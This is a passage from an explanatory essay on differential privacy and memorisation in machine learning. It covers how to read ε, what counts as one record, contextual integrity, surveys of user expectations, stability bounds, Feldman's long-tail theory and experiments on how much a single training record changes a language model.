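Even someone comfortable with probabilities can misread ε, because it limits a ratio between two probabilities and not the probabilities themselves. Cyffers illustrates this with a version of randomised response that has $K$ possible answers. The participant's device reports the true answer with probability

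$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{K - 1 + e^{\varepsilon}}$$

and otherwise picks one of the $K - 1$ wrong answers at random. Any given report is then $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as probable from someone for whom it is true as from anyone else.

With two answers and ε = ln 3, about 1.1, the formula gives 3/4, the same as the coin-flip survey. Suppose a phone instead reports its owner's favourite emoji, out of 3,790. At the same ε, it reports the true one with probability 3 / 3,792, or 0.08%. To be right 75% of the time, as in the coin-flip survey, it needs $e^{\varepsilon}$ = 3 × 3,789 = 11,367, or an ε of about 9.3, which researchers often consider very high. Cyffers argues that intuitions from coin flips are therefore usually too pessimistic about algorithms with many possible outputs.

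The example supports this only for some attackers. Someone who starts with no idea of the owner's favourite emoji has a 1 in 3,790 chance of guessing it. At ε = 9.3, the phone's report raises that chance to 75%. In the drug survey, an attacker who starts at 50% also ends at 75%, but has learned far less. An attacker who has already narrowed the emoji down to two can be 99.99% sure of the true one if the phone reports it, which happens about three times in four.

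A large ε can therefore still hinder an attacker trying to reconstruct unknown data, even if it guarantees little against one testing a specific guess, such as whether a particular record was in the training data (membership inference). Cyffers makes a similar distinction, citing evidence that attackers cannot reconstruct a dataset when ε is small relative to the number of dimensions in the data.

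### A secret in many records

The guarantee also depends on how many records contain the secret. Suppose Alice tells seven friends in a group chat that she is pregnant, and the group exchanges 30 messages about it. A developer trains a language model on the chat with ε = 1 and counts each message as a record. Removing any one message leaves 29 that contain the news, so the model could learn the secret without depending much on any single message.

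Because ε adds up across a group of records, the bound for all 30 messages together is $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion, which is no protection in practice. If the developer counts everything one person wrote as a single record, the bound for the eight friends is $e^8$, or about 2,981. Counting the whole chat as one record would lower the bound to about 2.7, but only if none of the friends mentions the pregnancy anywhere else. These figures are upper limits on what could leak, and the model may leak much less. But Alice cannot rely on a guarantee about her own messages when her friends' messages contain the same news.

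Brown and colleagues gave a similar example, in which news of a divorce spreads through text messages. They argued that secrets in language have no fixed boundaries that a developer could use to define a record, and concluded that developers should train language models on text that people wrote for the public.

The unit of privacy is what counts as one record. For *We Need a Standard*, Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 experts on differential privacy about what a label for a private system should disclose, and seven said the unit is often overlooked. One said that companies claim to protect each user when they protect each device. If Alice uses a phone and a laptop, a guarantee of ε = 1 per device gives her the weaker guarantee of ε = 2. Even specialists can be confused about the unit. An unclear statement about it in one data release led researchers to think the guarantee was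 weaker than it was.

The unit can also include a period of time. According to Cyffers, Apple's first deployment allowed a privacy budget of 16 per day. Under basic composition, that adds up to 112 in a week.

### Who receives the information

Alice told her doctor about her tuberculosis. She would not object if the doctor told a specialist who was treating her, but she would object if the doctor told her employer. The fact is the same in both cases, so a measure of how much information leaks cannot explain why she objects to only one.

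The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity does explain it. Under this theory, a flow of information respects privacy if it fits the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Cyffers lists five elements of a flow: the sender, the person the information is about, the recipient, the type of information and the conditions for sharing it, such as consent or a legal duty. Telling the employer changes the recipient and breaks the condition of medical confidence.

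Nothing in ε or δ represents the recipient or the conditions. If the hospital trains a model at ε = 1, the guarantee is the same whether it gives the weights to a cancer charity or sells them to an insurer. (Dwork's 2006 paper nevertheless credits conversations with Nissenbaum for the interest in privacy that led to it.)

Under contextual integrity, reusing public information can also violate privacy. In an example that Cyffers cites, a language model memorises an inventor's contact details from a patent, and they resurface in targeted advertising. Differential privacy could limit that memorisation if the patent were a record in the private dataset. But developers often train a model on public text first and count only the later, private training towards ε, so the inventor has no guarantee if the patent was in the public text.

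Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021), in *I need a better description*, used contextual integrity to study what people expect from differential privacy. In their first survey, 1,216 US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, imagined sharing either their salary with a transparency campaign or their medical records with a research non-profit. They chose which of six possible leaks they would want to know more about:

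| Possible leak | Share who cared |
|---|---|
| To other organisations that receive the data | 60% |
| To the organisation collecting the data | 55% |
| To hackers | 52% |
| To a data analyst working there | 44% |
| Through published charts | 41% |
| To law enforcement with a court order | 40% |

The researchers then told respondents how likely each of those leaks was. Among people worried about hackers, the odds of sharing were about three times as high when they heard there was no risk as when they heard the risk was greater than that of someone breaking into their bank account. Among people worried about charts, the stated risk made no significant difference.

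A typical deployment of differential privacy with a trusted curator protects only one of the six routes, published results. In this arrangement, called the central model, the curator keeps the true records, and hackers, staff or the police might obtain them. In the local model, people's own devices add the noise before sending anything, as in the coin-flip survey.

Public descriptions rarely mention whether a system uses the central or the local model. Cummings and colleagues collected 76 descriptions from companies, news outlets and academic papers, and condensed them into six short ones that represented the main themes. In their second survey, 1,208 people read one of the six or, in a control group, none. Each description raised expectations about at least one kind of leak. The one that promised "almost no risk" to people who join a dataset raised the odds of believing that hackers could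 not get the data by a factor of 2.6, although that belief would be wrong in the central model. Respondents were right about roughly half of the leaks if the system was central and fewer than half if it was local.

None of the descriptions made people significantly more willing to share. Cummings and colleagues suggest that a description seldom addressed the leak its reader cared about. They contrast their result with an earlier study by Xiong and colleagues, in which differential privacy did make people more willing to share sensitive data. That study used longer explanations and excluded participants who failed to understand them.

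Smart and colleagues tried to correct these expectations. After their interviews, they surveyed 698 people, who each read one of eight explanations of either the local or the central model. Some explanations included a label, modelled on food nutrition labels, that listed who could see a participant's data. On five true-or-false questions, people who saw a label got about one more answer right than people who read the best text from earlier research. Explanations without a label brought no significant improvement. How well people thought they understood was barely related to their scores.

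The labels listed the same leaks that the test covered, so a better score was likely. They also assumed a small ε and presented each leak as either possible or impossible. They corrected a mistake about who could see the data, but again suggested that privacy is all or nothing.

### Is ε itself to blame?

Critics regard the difficulty of interpreting ε as a flaw in differential privacy. They argue that a guarantee is of little use if the person relying on it cannot tell whether it is strong. The experts whom Dibia and colleagues interviewed disagreed on an acceptable range, with suggestions from 0.001 to 20. At 0.001, one record can make an output at most 0.1% more probable, and at 20, up to 485 million times as probable. Five experts favoured values of 4 or less. One said that anything above 10 is "basically no privacy", while another thought that up to 20 might be acceptable for data with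 many dimensions.

Cyffers replies that the difficulty comes from privacy risk itself, which depends on what attackers know, what they want and what they might do with the data. Methods without an ε involve the same uncertainty, but it isn't visible. Removing names, for example, requires no confusing parameter, but it failed to protect the governor of Massachusetts. Cyffers compares ε to the accuracy of a classifier. Most people cannot say how accurate a medical test needs to be without working through the consequences of its errors, but they don't conclude that accuracy is a bad measure.

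Alternatives that seem easier to explain can also fail in ways that ε would reveal. Under k-anonymity, for example, each person in a release shares their identifying details with at least $k - 1$ others. Suppose one release places Alice in a group whose members have all had either tuberculosis or asthma, and a second places her in a group with either tuberculosis or diabetes. Anyone who combines the two releases learns that she had tuberculosis. Differential privacy has rules for adding up the privacy loss from several releases. Cyffers wants anyone who promises privacy by other means to explain why their method works, instead of leaving researchers to break each one.

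Cyffers also warns that pressure to report a small ε encourages developers to change what ε measures. If 10,000 people each add Gaussian noise to the updates they send to a server, the ε for each person's protection from the server might be 10. The ε for the combined result is about 100 times smaller (the square root of 10,000), so the developer can report 0.1 without changing the algorithm or the noise. The smaller figure is correct only for outsiders who never see the individual updates. Another method, label differential privacy, protects only the value that a model learns to predict. A hospital could use it to report a small ε for diagnoses while leaving symptoms unprotected, even though someone could use an accurate model to infer the diagnosis from the symptoms.

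This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to replace differential privacy with a method that has no comparable guarantee, but it is less helpful to a hospital that has to choose a value for ε. Nanayakkara and colleagues showed that people can reason about ε when it is expressed as odds, which suggests that part of the problem is presentation. But to calculate those odds, they had to specify one count, one manager who knew every other answer, and a starting suspicion of 50%. A developer who trains a language model on millions of people's messages cannot list all the attackers or what they already know.

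Cyffers accepts that no single score can capture all five elements of contextual integrity, and recommends treating ε as an order of magnitude. On this view, developers and their critics should examine what counts as a record and as an output more closely than the exact value of ε.

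## Why doesn't a large dataset make each record negligible?

If a large dataset made each record's influence too small to matter, a developer would not need to choose an ε. There is a good argument that a large dataset does this. If $n$ values all lie between 0 and 1, changing one of them moves their average by at most $1/n$, which is one millionth for a million records. Training also adjusts a model's weights to reduce an average, the average loss over the dataset, and each record supplies only one of the $n$ terms.

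### Where the averaging argument holds

This argument can be proved for some training procedures. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) defines an algorithm as having uniform stability β if removing any one record from any dataset changes the model's loss on any example by at most β. It calls the algorithm stable if β shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of records.

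One of their examples covers a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Training minimises the average absolute error plus a penalty on large weights, equal to λ times the sum of the squared weights. If κ is the greatest length that any record's list of inputs can have, then

$$\beta \le \frac{\kappa^2}{2\lambda n}$$

With κ = 1, λ = 0.01 and a million records, removing one record changes the loss on any example by at most 0.00005.

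Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, proved similar limits for gradient descent. Imagine two runs on neighbouring datasets that make the same random choices and use one record per step. They stay identical until they draw the record that differs, which has a probability of 1/n at each step. That draw pushes the two sets of weights apart by at most $2\alpha L$, where α is the step size and $L$ is the greatest length a record's gradient can have. If the loss is convex (shaped like a single bowl) and smooth (its gradient changes gradually), and the steps are not too large, steps on the shared records never widen the gap. After $T$ steps, the expected difference in loss on any example is at most

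$$\frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t$$

With $L$ = 1, a million records and 10,000 steps of size 0.01, that is 0.0002.

The loss of a deep network is not convex, so steps on shared records can drive the two runs further apart. Hardt and colleagues have a weaker result for this case. It relies on the differing record usually turning up late, when the steps have become small, and it requires the step size to shrink at least as fast as $c/t$ at step $t$. Leaving out constants, the limit is

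$$\frac{T^{\,q/(q+1)}}{n}$$

where $q$ is $c$ multiplied by a number that measures how sharply the gradient can change. For one pass through a million records, this gives 0.001 if $q$ = 1 but 0.25 if $q$ = 9, on a loss that runs from 0 to 1. In the second case the guarantee has almost nothing to do with one in a million.

Deep networks break most of the assumptions behind these limits:

| Assumption | Typical deep network |
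|---|---|
| No record's gradient exceeds a fixed length | Fails unless the developer caps gradients |
| The loss is convex | Fails |
| The loss is smooth | Fails for the many networks whose units have a sharp corner in their response |
| Step sizes shrink like 1/t | Usually fails, because developers keep steps large for much of training |
| The model leaves a fair number of training errors | Often fails, because many networks fit nearly every training label |

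Theorists have relaxed some of these conditions, but progress is slow. *Generalization Error Bounds for Deep Neural Networks Trained by SGD* noted in 2022 that all stability results for non-convex losses and ordinary gradient descent had assumed smoothness. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) still describes success with deep networks as limited.

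Better mathematics cannot remove the last assumption in the table. Suppose a network always fits its training labels, so it predicts "cat" for a training photo labelled "cat". If someone relabels that photo "dog" and retrains the network, it predicts "dog". The loss on that photo changes by the largest possible amount, whether there are a thousand other photos or a billion. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) states the general result that an algorithm that fits its training data perfectly has no useful uniform stability.

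Even where stability holds, it does not guarantee privacy. Exact average salaries are stable, but two of them revealed what a departing employee earned.

### Small examples with large effects

In a dataset of 500,001 ones and 500,000 zeros, the median (the middle value when they are in order) is 1. Changing a single 1 to a 0 lowers the average by about a millionth, but it moves the median from 1 to 0, the full range of the data. The same would happen with a billion records if they were as evenly balanced. With 600,000 ones and 400,001 zeros, however, flipping the median would take 100,000 changes. So changing one record can flip the median of one dataset and have no effect on the median of another of the same size.

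The median flips only near a tie. Linear regression can go wrong without one. Suppose a model predicts $y = wx$ and training picks the slope $w$ with the smallest total squared error, which is

$$w = \frac{\sum x_i y_i}{\sum x_i^2}$$

A million records with $x$ = 1 and $y$ = 1 give a slope of 1,000,000 / 1,000,000 = 1. Adding one record with $x$ = 1,000 and $y$ = −1,000 adds −1,000,000 to the top of the fraction and 1,000,000 to the bottom, so the slope becomes 0 / 2,000,000 = 0. This record offsets the other million because its input is 1,000 times as large and the formula squares the input.

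Limiting the size of the values prevents this. If the developer restricts $x$ and $y$ to between −1 and 1, the new record becomes $x$ = 1 and $y$ = −1, and the slope is 0.999998. Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound for absolute error also depends on size. When κ rises from 1 to 1,000, the bound for a million records rises from 0.00005 to 50, which is too large to be useful.

Capping values does not help when a record is unusual rather than large. Suppose the hospital's model predicts how many days a patient will stay, with one weight for each diagnosis code, and Alice is the only patient with a certain code. The rest of the model predicts 5 days for her, but she stayed 19. For every other patient the input for that code is 0, so their records contribute nothing to that weight's gradient. Only Alice's record changes the weight, which rises until it reaches 14. Her record's one-millionth share of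 the average loss can slow this down, but no other record moves the weight back, and neither would the records of another million patients without the code.

A penalty on large weights does push back. If training minimises the average squared error plus λ times the squared weight, and the rest of the model stays fixed, the weight settles at

$$\frac{14}{1 + \lambda n}$$

With λ = 0.01 and a million patients, that is 0.0014 days. Alice's influence is now negligible, as expected from the averaging argument, but only because the model makes almost no use of the code. If the code does indicate a long stay, the prediction for the next patient who has it will be two weeks too short.

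Some models depend on single records by design. A nearest-neighbour model predicts a new patient's outcome by copying the outcome of the most similar patient in the training data. For a randomly chosen new patient, the chance that removing Alice's record changes the prediction is at most one in a million, on average over possible datasets. Bousquet and Elisseeff prove this, but they also point out that the method has only trivial uniform stability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, calls uniform stability "deliberately stringent" because it covers every test point, including a patient just like Alice. An insurer curious about Alice would ask about that patient rather than a random one, and the model would return Alice's outcome.

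According to Feldman, deep networks share some of this behaviour. Many records shape the answer where the training data are dense, but one record may determine it where they are sparse, even after more records are added elsewhere. A record's influence therefore depends on its size and rarity as well as its share of the data.

### Why accurate models fit single records

A developer might accept that unusual records can have a large influence and still expect good training to ignore them. Textbooks usually treat fitting an outlier as a mistake that makes predictions on new data worse. Feldman argued that for many real datasets the opposite is true:

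1. Each class of data contains many subgroups. Photos of birds, for example, vary by species, by angle and by whether the bird is flying or half hidden by leaves. A few subgroups are common and a great many are rare, a pattern that researchers call a long tail.
2. A dataset of $n$ records will therefore include many subgroups exactly once. Feldman calls these records singletons.
3. The model cannot reliably predict the label of a subgroup it has never seen. To get a singleton right, it has to memorise the label.
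4. If the singleton's subgroup makes up about 1/n of all data, memorising the label should improve accuracy on new data by about 1/n. If the subgroup is far rarer than that, memorising it gains almost nothing.
5. One example does not show which kind of subgroup it came from. A training procedure that wants the useful singletons has to memorise the useless ones too.

Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 records. The subgroups follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the records are singletons, and each one the model fails to fit lowers accuracy by at least 0.47/n, where n is the number of records. If the model fits none of the singletons, the loss is 0.17 × 0.47, or about 8 percentage points. With ten equally common labels, guessing still gets a tenth of them right,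 which reduces the loss to the 7 points that Feldman reports. The best possible error rate is about 15%, so a loss of 7 points is large.

Whether more data would help depends on where the new records come from. Under the same law, ten times as many records from the same 50,000 subgroups would cut the share of singletons from 17% to about 2%. But if the larger dataset also covered ten times as many subgroups, the share would fall only to about 15%. A developer who collects more text or images from new places may well be adding subgroups in this way.

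The argument also applies to some wrong labels. If most labels in the data are correct, the label on a singleton is the best guess about its subgroup, so the model should memorise it despite the risk of error. If the subgroup had many examples, the others would show that a label was wrong, and memorising it would do harm.

Feldman's measure of memorisation is counterfactual memorisation applied to a record's label, and differential privacy limits it directly. Suppose models trained without Alice's record predict her label correctly 10% of the time. At ε = 1, with a negligible δ, models trained with her record can predict it correctly at most 27% of the time. A model trained at ε = 1 therefore has to get most such singletons wrong. At ε = 8, the same calculation gives no limit.

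The theory shows what a model loses by not fitting singletons, but it doesn't fully explain learning. *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (2023) objects that Feldman gives no conditions under which learning from such data is sure to succeed. The size of the loss also depends on how many subgroups real data contain and how much one subgroup reveals about another, and nobody can measure either directly from a dataset.

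### Testing the theory on images

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on three image datasets. Retraining without each image in turn would have taken millions of runs, so they compared models trained on random subsets, as Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues later did with documents. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, they trained 2,000 models, each on a random 70% of the images. They trained 4,000 models in the same way on CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits).

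About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3, meaning that training on the image raised the model's chance of classifying it correctly by at least 30 percentage points. Removing all of these images from the training set lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 points, compared with about 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images. The memorised images therefore helped accuracy slightly more than average, and they included mislabelled photos as well as unusual ones.

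More specifically, the theory predicts that single training images should determine the model's answers for particular test images. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class where the model had memorised the training image and including it in training raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
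| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in those pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images that depended on only one training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

The digits vary little and have many examples per class, so it makes sense that they produced few pairs. On CIFAR-100, removing the training images in these pairs lowered overall accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72% to 45%, which accounted for nearly all of the overall drop. As the theory predicts, the removed images strongly affected a few test images and barely affected the rest.

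Some of this effect comes from how the datasets were assembled. When a training image raised accuracy on a test image by more than 40 points, the two were almost always near-duplicates or photos from the same series. A model that memorises one will recognise the other, but new photos in the real world seldom have a near-duplicate in the training data. However, more than 80% of the influences were below 40 points, and most of those pairs were similar pictures from different sources.

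Duplicates within the training set cause the opposite error. If the set contains two copies of a photo, leaving out one usually leaves the other in place, so the model still gets the photo right and the score is low. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (2023) makes this criticism and finds duplicated images that models memorised despite their low scores.

*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) extended the test from images to language tasks and found that removing the most memorised examples hurt accuracy more than removing random ones. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues, using simple models, that a model can also combine rare examples it has memorised to handle cases it has never seen.

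Removing records shows how much they mattered, but it also shrinks the dataset. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, kept all the records and suppressed memorisation instead. They gave each training image an extra, random label and trained a small additional layer to predict it from the network's internal description of the image. Random labels follow no pattern, so the layer can succeed only if the description identifies individual images. On ImageNet, the layer predicted about 70% of the labels correctly by the end of training. The researchers then penalised the main network whenever the layer succeeded.

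The penalty raised accuracy on new ImageNet images by 1.5 points, to 68.5%, but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100. When Becker and colleagues trained on only part of ImageNet, the penalty helped only if that part was large. On a version of ImageNet in which some classes have few examples, the network could no longer predict those classes correctly with the penalty. They conclude that memorisation helps where examples are scarce and can hurt where they are plentiful.

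The network's accuracy on ImageNet improved when the researchers penalised memorisation in only the last of its 12 layers. Memorisation increased in several earlier layers, so the gain does not show that the network did without it. When the researchers penalised all 12 layers, they suppressed memorisation throughout the network, and the gain disappeared. These results fit Feldman's argument better than the ImageNet gain alone would suggest.

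### Memorising details that do not matter

Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) proved in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* that for some tasks an accurate model must retain almost everything about many of its training records, including details irrelevant to the task, and not just their labels. If the hospital's task were one of these, its model might have to memorise the address of a patient with a rare disease as well as her diagnosis.

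One of their tasks works roughly as follows. Suppose each patient's file consists of 10,000 yes-or-no facts. Each disease fixes 400 of them, and the other 9,600 are random. The model is trained on the file of one patient with a certain disease and must later recognise others who have it. A single file doesn't show which 400 facts the disease fixes, so the model's best method is to compare new patients with the whole file. A patient with the same disease will match on the 400 fixed facts and about half of the other 9,600, or about 5,200 in total. An unrelated patient will match on about 5,000, give or take 50. The gap of 200 is four times the typical variation, so the model will rarely be wrong.

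Now suppose the model keeps only 1,000 of the facts, chosen at random, of which about 40 are relevant. A patient with the disease matches on about 520 and an unrelated patient on about 500, give or take 16, so the model will often confuse the two. The model needs the full file to be accurate, although 96% of the file is irrelevant.

Brown, Bun and colleagues prove that this holds for any training algorithm and model type, provided the model's accuracy is close to the best possible. In the tasks they study, a large share of the records are the only examples of their subgroup. For a second task, an abstract version of predicting the next symbol in a text, the model must encode nearly all the information in such records. These records are also the most likely to be sensitive, since they come from people with few others like them.

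The proof is about how much information the model contains and doesn't give a practical way to extract it. In experiments on artificial data, the researchers recovered singletons from simple classifiers by querying them, but a large model might store the same information in a form much harder to read. The tasks are also deliberately simple, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) questions how far the result applies to more typical datasets.

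One reason for doubt is that the proof treats subgroups as independent, so nothing the model learns about one disease helps with another. A real model might learn from common diseases that addresses never matter, and then discard the address of a patient with a rare one. Brown, Bun and colleagues expect weaker versions of their result to hold without independence, as long as the model cannot tell useful details from useless ones. It is plausible that a model could not tell whether an odd laboratory value is useful, but much less plausible that it could not tell for an address.

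Several examples of the same disease also make the task easier. If ten patients have it, an irrelevant fact has only about a 1 in 512 chance of being the same for all ten. The model can keep the facts all ten share, which are the 400 relevant ones and about 19 others, and discard the rest.

In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) worked out how quickly the need to memorise falls as a subgroup gains examples. They count only information about the particular records, not what the model has learned about the subgroup as a whole. For the task with fixed and random facts, the necessary amount falls by a factor of about four with each additional example. For another task, in which each subgroup is a cloud of points around an unknown centre, it falls more slowly, in inverse proportion to the number of examples, so ten examples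 cut it to about a tenth. They consider this second task closer to how neural networks represent data.

Adding data makes a record less important only if the new examples come from the same subgroup. Feldman and colleagues extend their result to datasets with many subgroups, where the subgroups with the fewest examples add most to what the model must memorise. If the hospital adds a million patients and none has Alice's disease, the model must memorise as much about her as before.

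## How much does one ordinary record change a large model?

Most records in a large dataset are less unusual than Alice's file. A record of ordinary web text shares its vocabulary, grammar and most of its facts with many others, so a model is less likely to memorise it. To find out how much such a record matters, researchers can train models with and without it, then compare their weights, their behaviour on other text, and their predictions on the record itself. The size of the effect can vary greatly between these measures.

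### One row swapped at step 200

Speck and Shepard made all three comparisons in August 2026. They trained 32 models of OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 design, four for each of eight random seeds. Runs with the same seed were identical until step 200 of 9,536. At that step, one run, the twin, trained on its normal batch of 256 rows. In each of the other three, Speck and Shepard replaced one row with 1,024 tokens of other text that included a 194-token passage. The first passage told the true story of Jimmie Nicol, who stood in for the Beatles' drummer in 1964. The second was about an invented pianist for the band, Gizmo Harrington, and the third was random keyboard characters. After step 200, all four runs trained on the same batches.

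One row is 0.4% of a batch of 256, but for the two stories, swapping it changed the batch's gradient by about 2.2% of its length. This happens because the gradients of different rows partly cancel in the average, making it much shorter than a typical row's own gradient.

The models learned the stories from this single exposure. Fifty steps later, models that had trained on a story predicted it better than models with the same seed that had trained on a different passage. Their loss was lower by 0.039 nats per token for the invented story and 0.044 for the true one (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), and it was lower at all eight seeds. A gap of 0.039 makes each token about 4% more probable on average, and the whole 194-token story about 1,900 times as probable. The story was still far too improbable for the model to write unprompted.

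By the last step, the researchers no longer detected a gap for either story. They would probably have detected a gap of 0.025 or more for the invented story, so its original gap of 0.039 had almost certainly shrunk. For the true story, they could reliably detect only gaps of 0.079 or more, so its original gap of 0.044 might not have shrunk at all. Even a gap of 0.02, too small for either test to detect reliably, would make a whole story about 48 times as probable.

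The distance between the weights did the opposite and grew throughout training:

| Difference caused by the swapped row | 50 steps later | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between weights, as a share of the distance between runs with different seeds | 0.4% | 44.1% |
| Loss on the same batch of ordinary text | about 0.006 nats | about 0.0015 nats |
| Loss on the story | about 0.04 nats | none detected |

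At every checkpoint, random characters moved the weights the same distance as the stories did, to within 2%. The distance therefore shows that something in the data changed, but gives little information about what the row contained.

Two models can have weights that are far apart and still behave similarly. To check for this, Speck and Shepard mixed the weights of each pair in 21 proportions, from all of one model to all of the other, and measured each mixture's loss on held-out text. The mixtures work about as well as the originals if training led both models to essentially the same solution, and worse if it did not. The largest rise in loss, called the loss barrier, averaged 4.93 nats between runs with different seeds but only 0.15 nats, or 3.0% as much, between a run with a swapped row and its twin.

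The 44.1% and 3.0% figures aren't directly comparable. Networks trained from different seeds can do the same computation with their internal units in a different order, which exaggerates the distance between them, so the 44.1% is too low if anything. The worst mixtures of models with different seeds had a loss of about 8.1 nats, not far below the 10.8 that random guessing would give, so that barrier had little room to be larger.

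Averages over held-out text can also hide changes in particular predictions. At the end of training, one group of models with a swapped row differed from their twins by 0.052 nats per token on a held-out story. Speck and Shepard attribute this to drift common to all the models with swapped rows. *Leave-one-out Unfairness* (2021) studies the harm such changes could do by examining how likely a model's prediction for one person is to change because one other person was in the training data. For example, adding Alice's file to a hospital model's training data could change the model's diagnosis of another patient without changing its overall accuracy.

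The experiment covers one model size, one dataset and one pair of stories. The timing of the swap may matter even more, because it came 2% of the way through training and more than 9,000 later steps could have erased its effect. A row in the final batch would have no later training to weaken its effect.

### How a small change spreads

One row can move the weights almost half as far as a new seed because later steps, which start from slightly different weights in the two runs, can amplify the difference. For a single weight, if $d$ is the gap between the runs, η the step size and $h$ the curvature of the loss (how fast its gradient changes as the weight moves), one step of gradient descent turns the gap into approximately

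$$d_{\text{new}} = (1 - \eta h)\, d$$

The gap shrinks where $h$ is positive, if the steps are not too large, and grows where $h$ is negative, which can happen in a deep network. If the gap grew by 1% per step, it would be about seven times as large after 200 steps.

In the runs with the invented story, the distance from the twin rose from 1.38 to 8.72 between steps 249 and 299, or about 3.8% per step. Growth then slowed, and about halfway through training the distance levelled off at less than half the distance between runs with different seeds. If it had kept growing at 3.8% per step, it would have exceeded the distance between those runs within 120 steps after step 299.

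Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, studied this sensitivity directly, mostly in small image classifiers. They copied a network at a chosen point in training, altered the copy's weights slightly, and trained both on identical batches. At the very start of training, changing a single weight was enough to produce a loss barrier between the finished networks. The same alterations had much less effect when made just 0.5% of the way through. After the halfway point, alterations had to be about a tenth as large as the initial weights to produce any barrier. As in Speck and Shepard's runs, the gap between the networks did not grow exponentially over training.

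Speck and Shepard swapped their row about 2% of the way through training. In Kwok and colleagues' networks, the most sensitive period would have ended by then. This may be why the barrier was so small, and swapping a row in one of the first batches might have a larger effect. But Kwok and colleagues altered weights rather than data, and the sensitivity depended on the network's design and training schedule. They also found little or no correlation between distance and barrier in language models that they fine-tuned (trained further on a new task).

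A tiny change to one weight can start the same process, so a large final distance does not show that a model has stored anything from a record.

### One pair of runs and the range of possible models

A large distance between twins also doesn't show that training violates differential privacy, which compares the probabilities of all possible models with and without a record. Suppose that training spins a wheel with 100 equally likely numbers and outputs the result, and that Alice's record moves the result forward by 44 places. Every pair of runs with the same spin differs by 44 places, but each number has a probability of 1% with or without her record, so the procedure satisfies the definition at ε = 0. Someone who sees the output learns nothing about whether Alice's record was used unless they also know the spin.

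Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, carried out the equivalent attack on a simple model that classifies pictures of clothing. Their attacker knew the rest of the dataset and the exact order of the batches, so it could repeat the training with and without a record and see which result matched the original model. The attack identified records from the fifth pass through the data with 97% accuracy, even after 95 more passes. Without this knowledge, the attacker's accuracy fell steadily as training continued. A privacy guarantee that relies on random choices during training therefore depends on keeping those choices secret.

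In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) propose measuring a record's influence by how much it changes the distribution of possible training results, including its average, spread or shape. In one example, they trained networks to learn a curve from a small set of points. Removing one point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run.

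Counterfactual memorisation compares only averages, so it could miss a change of this kind. Differential privacy accounts for it because the definition applies to every set of outputs, including extreme predictions. *Leave-one-out Distinguishability in Machine Learning* (2023) also measures how much adding a few records to the training set changes the distribution of a model's outputs, and it checks the results against membership inference.

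Speck and Shepard's experiment provides only limited evidence about these distributions. The gap of 0.039 nats stood out because they compared runs with the same seed. An outsider with one finished model and nothing to compare it with might not notice it. But eight seeds are far too few to detect rare results. If a record raised the probability of some revealing output from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, eight runs would most likely never produce that output.

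### Estimating influence without retraining

Repeating the experiment for every record would be impractical. One of Speck and Shepard's runs took 9.8 hours, so testing each of the 2.4 million records with eight seeds would take more than 21,000 years on one machine. Researchers therefore estimate each record's effect, and the best-known method is influence functions.

Suppose that training finds the weights θ with the lowest average loss over $N$ records. Removing record $k$ moves this lowest point to θ′, and influence functions estimate the move as

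$$\theta' - \theta \approx \frac{1}{N}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_k$$

where $\nabla \ell_k$ is the gradient of the record's own loss at θ. $H$, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the average loss in every direction. A record has more influence if it pulls hard on the weights, or pulls in a direction where the loss is nearly flat and the other records resist little.

The formula works well for an average. The average salary is the number that minimises the average of half the squared distance to each salary, and for this loss $H$ is 1. If 1,000 employees earn 50,000 on average and one who earns 150,000 leaves, the estimated change in the average is (50,000 − 150,000) / 1,000 = −100, and the true change is −100.1.

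Deep networks don't meet the assumptions behind the formula. Their loss has many low points, different seeds lead to different ones, and developers usually stop training before it reaches any of them. For a model with 124 million weights, $H$ would have about 15 quadrillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Speck and Shepard cite a 2022 study that found influence functions do not approximate the effect of retraining a neural network without a record.

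Mlodozeniec and colleagues partly defend influence functions by proving that they approximate a slower method, unrolled differentiation, when training is long enough. Unrolled differentiation follows the effect of giving a record slightly less weight through every step of training, and does not require the loss to have a single lowest point. But both methods extrapolate from slightly reducing a record's weight to removing the record completely, and unrolled differentiation tends to be more accurate in experiments.

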